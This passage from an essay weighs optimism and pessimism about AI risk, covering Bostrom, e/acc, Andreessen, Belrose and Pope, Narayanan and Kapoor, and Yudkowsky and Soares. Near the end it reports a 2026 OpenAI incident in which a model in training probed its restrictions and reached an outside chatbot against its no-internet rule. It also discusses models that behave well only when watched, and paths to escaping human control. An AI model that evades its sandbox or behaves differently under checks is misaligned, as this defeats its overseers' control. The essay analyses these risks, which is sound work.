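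Yudkowsky's guardrails and padding are enclaves of this kind, so Nielsen's point is consistent with the essay, but it exposes an imbalance. Yudkowsky fills his what-if universe with predators, disease and a contented mass murderer, and mentions protection mainly as something people might one day build, although they had already built a lot of it by 2008. This omission doesn't affect the claim that nothing rules out disaster, but a reader who took the essay's examples as a fair sample of what unguided physics produces would end up too pessimistic.

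Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, proposed in 2019, is straining Nielsen's own optimism. In Nielsen's rough version, many civilisations could discover a technology that will destroy them. If the hypothesis is true, the ability to understand and control nature, which lets people build safe places, would also lead them to the technology that destroys those places. Nielsen calls belief in the hypothesis a particular form of deep atheism and a denial of optimistic cosmism.

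Making an atomic bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial effort. In his best-known illustration, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easier way, so that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through some metal between two sheets of glass. Sooner or later some angry or deranged person would have destroyed a city, then another would have done the same, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. The difficulty of building a bomb had nothing to do with human welfare, and people discovered it only by doing the research.

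However, Nielsen's summary leaves out a qualification. Bostrom argues that devastation becomes extremely likely unless the civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need every state to cooperate, and at least a few people would use a destructive technology if they had it. A civilisation that changed enough in these ways might survive even if nuclear weapons were easy to make, although the surveillance needed could itself be a serious danger.

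With this condition, the hypothesis is compatible with optimistic cosmism. Nielsen admires protections such as courts and treaties, and Bostrom argues that a civilisation may need far stronger ones. Nielsen's optimism would be mistaken if such protections always came too late, so the dispute depends on timing, which Deutsch's principle leaves open.

The absence of any sign of aliens is weak evidence that civilisations usually destroy themselves. Nielsen quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who wrote in 1978 about scientists puzzled by this absence. One explanation Sagan mentioned is that technical civilisations destroy themselves before getting much further than ours. Another is that we are among the first. It could also be that life hardly ever starts. The absence is particularly weak evidence about AI, because a machine that wiped out its makers and then spread across the galaxy ought to be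 as easy to see as the makers would have been.

### Can anyone be right about the universe as a whole?

One reader on LessWrong objected that trust and distrust are social emotions, so someone who distrusts nature is still treating it as a person. The reader thought deep atheism might in some cases be only "a valence-swap away" from theism, with a bad parent in place of a good one. A more thorough atheism would stop attributing thoughts and wishes to nature, and then to governments, companies, ideas and AI.

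Carlsmith invites the objection that he sees a mind in nature by describing it as a terrible mother who eats her babies. The objection is weaker against the underlying ideas. People who say they trust a rope mean only that they expect it to hold, and Yudkowsky's neutral universe likewise has no malice. The reader's advice to stop seeing minds in things could mislead people about AI, because finding out whether a machine makes plans and pursues goals requires looking at how that machine works.

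Nielsen doubts the vocabulary for different reasons. He notes that a person can believe in God and still find reality hostile, as the Christian writer C. S. Lewis did for a time after his wife died of cancer. Words such as "friendly" and "hostile" also come from the lives of social mammals, and he thinks turning the correctness of deep atheism into a scientific question would take a great deal of work. He treats deep atheism mostly as a stance that people acquire from temperament, upbringing and experience, and often least of all from argument.

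In a review written two years after Carlsmith's essay, the reviewer who had defended a mathematical kind of morality went further and doubted that anyone could establish whether deep atheism is true, because people cannot fully spell out their values or their deepest expectations about reality. The reviewer thought a skilled writer could make either side persuasive, and suspected that the belief didn't rest on the arguments. The reviewer also advised ordinary people against adopting deep atheism as a creed, and did not expect good consequences if they did.

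This doubt is reasonable about a person's attitude to existence as a whole, but it doesn't extend to the individual claims that attitude combines. People who disagree about whether the universe is friendly can still count how many patients a treatment saves, test whether an institution keeps its promises, and observe how an AI behaves when its goals conflict with its instructions.

Yudkowsky's test for optimists also applies to pessimists. He asks people who feel that all will be well to name what specifically would prevent the worst from happening, and someone who feels sure of ruin can likewise ask what would prevent people from avoiding it. The universe's indifference is not an answer, because it is as indifferent to failure as to success. An answer has to name an obstacle, such as too little time, no second attempt, or a kind of training that cannot produce the goals its designers want.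 Yudkowsky's later pessimism about AI depends on obstacles like these, which people can examine one by one.

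## 2022 to 2026: AI optimists and pessimists without a guarantee

One person may expect AI to turn out well because they believe something guarantees it, and another because they have looked at how companies build AI and judge disaster unlikely. Asking what would change their minds is a good way to tell them apart, and it works equally well on people who expect ruin.

### A thermodynamic god

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose movement that formed on social media in 2022. Its members want AI to advance as fast as possible, with "no guardrails or gatekeepers", according to Kevin Roose's *The Automation Race*. Its best-known founder, who posts as Based Beff Jezos, is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who co-founded the company Extropic. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him telling rivals that they are building an artificial god in the human image, while e/acc is building "the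 conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us".

Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, base their argument on the physicist Jeremy England's work on matter that receives a steady supply of energy, such as sunlight. They write that such matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of that energy and gives it off as heat. Living things are good at this and copy themselves, so they spread. Intelligence helps them find more energy, and markets do the same on a larger scale. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy and gives it off as heat, and that people should help this process along instead of trying to control it.

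They describe e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". They also write that there is "no need to worry" about intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. This is a claim about what is likely, so it falls just short of a guarantee. But it is still default optimism, based on a physical theory, because they think the tendency is so strong that nobody needs to examine a particular AI before trusting it.

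Their process would not protect people even if it worked as they describe. They have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future with clever machines and no humans could count as a success. The young Yudkowsky likewise trusted that a superintelligence would act rightly, whether or not humanity survived. A defender of the movement has reported that Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would have less value. But in a neutral universe, the badness of an outcome doesn't by itself make it less likely.

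In *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong writer who worked through England's paper finds no mistake in his derivation but thinks it can't support e/acc. England built on a 1999 result about processes that can run forwards or backwards. The forward version is e^σ times as likely as the reverse, where σ is the entropy (roughly, disorder) the process produces, in suitable units. A billiard ball that rolls to a stop might leave a third of a joule of heat in the table. The chance that the table will push the ball back along its path is one in a number with more than ten billion billion digits.

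England extended this result to compare two states that a system might end up in. His formula has four terms:

- how close each state is to thermal equilibrium
- how easily the process leading to it could reverse
- how much energy it dissipates on average
- how consistent that dissipation is from one path to another

Only the third term makes a state more likely simply because it uses more energy. If one state scores 5 higher than another on that term but 8 lower on the other terms combined, it is about twenty times less likely, because e^−3 is about 1/20.

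Predicting whether life will appear on a planet therefore still requires studying that planet's chemistry. Mercury turns roughly as much sunlight into heat as the Earth does, but nothing lives there. The formula also requires an outside source of useful energy, which the universe as a whole doesn't have, as far as anyone knows. The LessWrong writer points out that if the universe did favour whatever makes the most entropy, it would favour black holes over life, because dropping nutrients into a black hole creates far more entropy than bacteria could by eating them.

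Even if there is a tendency towards more intelligence, its existence wouldn't give people a reason to promote it either. Nature also had a "penchant for infant death", as the same writer remarks, and people were right to resist it. If the tendency towards intelligence were too strong to resist, it wouldn't need a movement to speed it up.

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* also contains an argument about markets that doesn't depend on the physics. The argument is that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic society, whereas in a competitive market people try many things at once and keep what works. Jezos and bayeslord cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more. Suppose half a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three, for an average of 2. If the young take after their parents, three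 quarters of the next generation will be the more fertile type, and the average will rise to 2.5. If everyone had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at 2.

Markets often do better than regulators, and evidence can settle where. But fitness in Fisher's theorem means only leaving more copies, so a virus can be fit too. Selection improves a population by removing its failures, so it can't help after a failure that leaves no survivors.

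Verdon has more recently argued about who should control AI. Reason interviewed him about decentralisation and a "Second Amendment for AI". In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on whether AI progress can or should be steered and on the risks of concentrated power. Anyone who fears concentrated power accepts that technology can go badly if people choose badly. Verdon doesn't seem to have given up the physics, though, since his interview with the physicist Stephen Hsu, *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, has a chapter of about 23 minutes on it.

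### Andreessen's manifesto

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. In it, he writes that there is no material problem, whether caused by nature or technology, "that cannot be solved with more technology".

VentureBeat took Marc Andreessen to mean that technological progress will "invariably" improve society. Andreessen denies being a utopian, but David Meyer (2023) calls him one in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's denial is fair, because he promises no perfect world and expects new problems to keep coming. But his statement about material problems, like Deutsch's principle of optimism, does not guarantee that a solution will arrive in time.

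Andreessen's case against slowing AI down is better because it depends on quantities. He argues that any delay will lead to deaths that AI would have prevented. Suppose a year's delay leads to a million such deaths but halves the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the delay saves 4 million lives on average, which is more than the million lost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the delay saves only 400,000, which is fewer. His conclusion therefore follows only if the risk is very low.

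In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen argued that AI has no goals and doesn't want to kill anyone because it isn't alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a claim about how machines behave, so evidence can count against it. But being alive is the wrong test for safety, which depends on whether an AI can work towards a result that its owners have forbidden. A chess program isn't alive and may not want anything the way people do, yet it reliably finds moves that defeat its opponent.

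In his manifesto, Andreessen also blames the fear of AI on old stories. He writes that the myth of Prometheus, retold as Frankenstein and the Terminator, "haunts our nightmares". Paige Hagy (2023) tries to explain this line in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein*. Yudkowsky had explained optimists' views in a similar way in 2008, but neither explanation is evidence about AI.

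Andreessen seems to stand by the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 his firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation in which he and his business partner answer questions about it.

### Machines that learn human values

Late in 2023 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published "AI Is Easy to Control". According to the researcher Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 1 per cent and called this "a tail risk worth considering". Their estimate implies that they didn't think humanity's survival was guaranteed. Belrose has said that their "optimism" means the factual belief that it is easy to give AI the goals people want, together with a few ethical and political values.

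Even a 1 per cent chance of human extinction is high. From their most cautious starting point, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put the risk from all natural causes in a century at no more than one in 870, and 1 per cent is nearly nine times that limit.

Belrose and Pope base their low figure on how developers train an AI model. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. When it gives a poor answer, the training program calculates how each weight contributed and adjusts them all slightly to make a better answer more likely. Parents and governments can influence a person only from outside, but developers can read and change every weight, and they can put a model through the same situation as often as they like. Belrose and Pope add that human values can't be very complicated, since children learn them within a few years, so they expect a model trained on human writing to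 learn those values before it becomes capable enough to be dangerous.

This weakens the argument from the fragility of value, which is strongest if somebody has to write the values down. Current models discuss moral questions fluently, so they have learned a great deal about what people value. They could still fail to act on those values, just as con artists understand honesty but deceive people. Belrose and Pope can answer that training changes what a model does as well as what it knows. But trainers can correct only the behaviour they see, so they would give the same reward to a model that behaves well because it has good goals and to one that behaves well because it expects to be checked.

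Soares replied to the essay, which he said he had only skimmed, in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*. He agreed that having the weights is a reason for hope but thought there was a huge gap between having them and understanding them. He expected researchers to eventually work out what goes on inside AI systems, but perhaps too late. With a powerful enough AI, he wrote, "you die if you get it wrong", and nobody can retrain it and try again.

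Byrnes argued that even if Belrose and Pope were right about the technology, an easy method of control would protect people only if everyone who builds a powerful AI used it. He also thought future systems might not learn the way today's language models do, in which case the evidence from those models wouldn't apply to them.

In 2024 Belrose and Pope criticised an argument much like the one about good being a narrow target. Some pessimists reason that an AI could do well in training with any of countless goals, and that most of those goals would be bad. Belrose and Pope answered that the same reasoning would prove that AI never works. A model can fit a thousand labelled photographs in countless ways, nearly all of which would give nonsense on the next photograph. Trained models still label new photographs well, because training doesn't pick among those ways at random. This is a good reply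 to anyone who merely counts possible minds, but it doesn't show which goals training tends to produce. Researchers still have to find that out by studying models.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published "AI as Normal Technology" in April 2025. They describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". The word "should" suggests that they don't consider control guaranteed, since they would then have no need to recommend it. They also compare AI with electricity, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant.

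Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as a language model, from the products companies make with it and from the spread of those products. As a product spreads, people first adopt it for simple tasks and much later reorganise their work around it. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and power companies to be at least as slow with AI, because mistakes there have serious consequences and the law often requires caution.

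If AI spreads slowly, people would have time to notice its faults. An AI that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to turn the world into paperclips would presumably fail at ordinary office work first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. Engineers can also limit a system's access, monitor it and keep a way to shut it off, whatever its goals are. So Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They oppose drastic measures against superintelligence because these could make matters worse if AI is a normal technology.

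In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic grants that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. But the critic thinks the paper moves too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to "AI resembles past technologies", because the effects may be gradual only at first. Unlike electricity, AI already helps to build its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the speed-up to AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

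METR's finding exposes a gap in the argument that AI's slow spread offers protection. Hospitals may take twenty years to trust a new model, but the company that trained it can start using it to develop the next one within a week. If the danger comes from AI inside AI companies, slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since said that their view could be wrong. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the forecasters behind the scenario "AI 2027", who expect far faster change. Both sides agreed that if AI soon matched people at nearly everything, it would not be a normal technology.

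### "Everyone, everywhere on Earth"

Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025. If any group builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". That goes far beyond the claim in *Beyond the Reach of God* that nothing rules extinction out. To get there, they need several further steps:

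1. Companies grow AI systems by training and don't design them piece by piece, so nobody knows how to give one a chosen goal.
2. Training a system to succeed at hard tasks makes it pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will differ from the ones its trainers intended.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would use the Earth's resources for its own purposes, and people couldn't stop it.
5. People won't get a second attempt, because the first real test of their methods will be on a machine that can kill them.

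Yudkowsky and Soares support the third step with a comparison to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked sweet food, because sugar supplied energy. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost none. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in the same way, by producing a preference for something that merely accompanied success. The comparison shows that this can happen, but it is a single case, and training differs from evolution. As Belrose and Pope emphasise, natural selection could only keep or discard whole animals and their genes, whereas developers correct a model's weights directly, many thousands of times.

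The conclusion can be nearly certain only if each of the five steps is even more certain. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 59 per cent chance. For the conclusion to reach 95 per cent, each step needs about 99 per cent. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, the conclusion has a 3 per cent chance.

Yudkowsky has long warned against this kind of multiplication. He argues that people who split a conclusion into stages tend to give each stage too low a probability and to forget that there may be several ways to reach the conclusion. For example, if an AI has two independent ways to escape human control, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 96 per cent. His warning is sound, but he and Soares still have to show that there are several such ways and that each is likely to work.

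Reviewers disagreed about how well they had done so. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than their earlier writings but "significantly less coherent", with premises they don't fully explain. Jakub Kraus (2025) states his main objection in his title, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Unsettled questions give us good reason to worry but little reason to be nearly certain. Mowshowitz, who otherwise agreed with the book's thesis, wanted to add "probably" before "dies". The reviewer in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* refused to use the book to reflect on its author or its cultural moment, because the only question that matters is whether its central claim is correct.

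The fifth step returns to Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson about sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue that even gradual progress eventually leads to a first machine that could defeat humanity, and that methods that worked on weaker machines may fail on that one.

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident in the book's conclusion, but they don't treat ruin as guaranteed. The conclusion applies only if somebody builds the machine, and they wrote the book to persuade governments to forbid that. If the conclusion has a 95 per cent chance of being right and the machine has a 50 per cent chance of being built this way, the risk from it is about 48 per cent. Yudkowsky came closer to fatalism in an ostensibly joking post of 1 April 2022. Kraus quotes him writing there that humanity obviously "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". People were visibly making more of an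 effort in 2026 than when he wrote that.

### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In the summer of 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a statement that AI could help create a dramatically better future, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". By Yudkowsky's account, few AI researchers worried about this when he wrote *Beyond the Reach of God*. The signatories asked the US government to support tools for slowing down automated AI development.

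That July, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, was also hacked in an incident involving OpenAI. The panel on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* discussed why the incident had moved public opinion when years of talk about extinction had not. By then, Soares was appearing on American commentator Tucker Carlson's show. People who expect society to react in time can count this as evidence for their view, although nothing guaranteed that people could recover from the first alarming incident.

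OpenAI published several cases of its agents misbehaving, one of which led it to stop work on its best models. On 20 September, one of these models was given a training exercise to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it probed its restrictions, reached an outside chatbot and sent it a question about France, then 18 requests for help. The automatic stop didn't trigger. Staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

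This counts against Andreessen's comparison with a toaster, since a toaster doesn't try to get around the person who unplugged it. It also supports the second of Yudkowsky and Soares's steps, that training produces persistence. It is much weaker support for their third step, because the model was pursuing the task its trainers had set and showed no sign of a strange goal. Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that people noticed, shut the model down and repaired the fault. But the model was still in training, so slow adoption by institutions such as hospitals and courts could not have helped.

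OpenAI said its safety case, the written argument that the exercise was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". Its engineers had relied on a barrier that was not guaranteed to hold. The company said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further for weaknesses. It also installed two layers of network blocking.

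When people catch and repair a harm, that is evidence that they can do so again, but not that they always will. Suppose a company has caught twenty incidents and missed none. By Laplace's rule, the next one has about a 1 in 22 chance of getting past it. Even that estimate assumes the company is right that it missed none, and its records can't include incidents that nobody noticed. The public may learn of fewer still. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that other companies would decide whether to disclose the weaknesses OpenAI's agents had found in their systems.

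Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown that September in "We Must Pace the Frontier". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Donald Trump refused and China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The rivals' agreement on caution should surprise anyone who expected humanity not to try, but it doesn't bind the governments that could enforce a slowdown.

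In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and that no incident had prompted this. He called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, according to WPXI. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't panic.

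Amodei's view of the risk is close to what Yudkowsky said about guardrails in 2008. Amodei offers no guarantee, writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero", but he says the right choices can make them very small. That claim needs evidence, and Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz isn't a fatalist. A few days earlier, he had written in *AI #196* that he was thankful people were not dead yet, "nor do we yet seem doomed". But he thinks Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate for the machines it is trying to build.

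Other critics want a ban. Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and because he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

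That promise ties his optimism to evidence, at least in principle. He also proposes that regulators block any model that passes certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. But he gives no figures for those levels, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out, and would let a qualified agency set them. Until somebody does, people outside Anthropic can't tell which test result should make the company stop.
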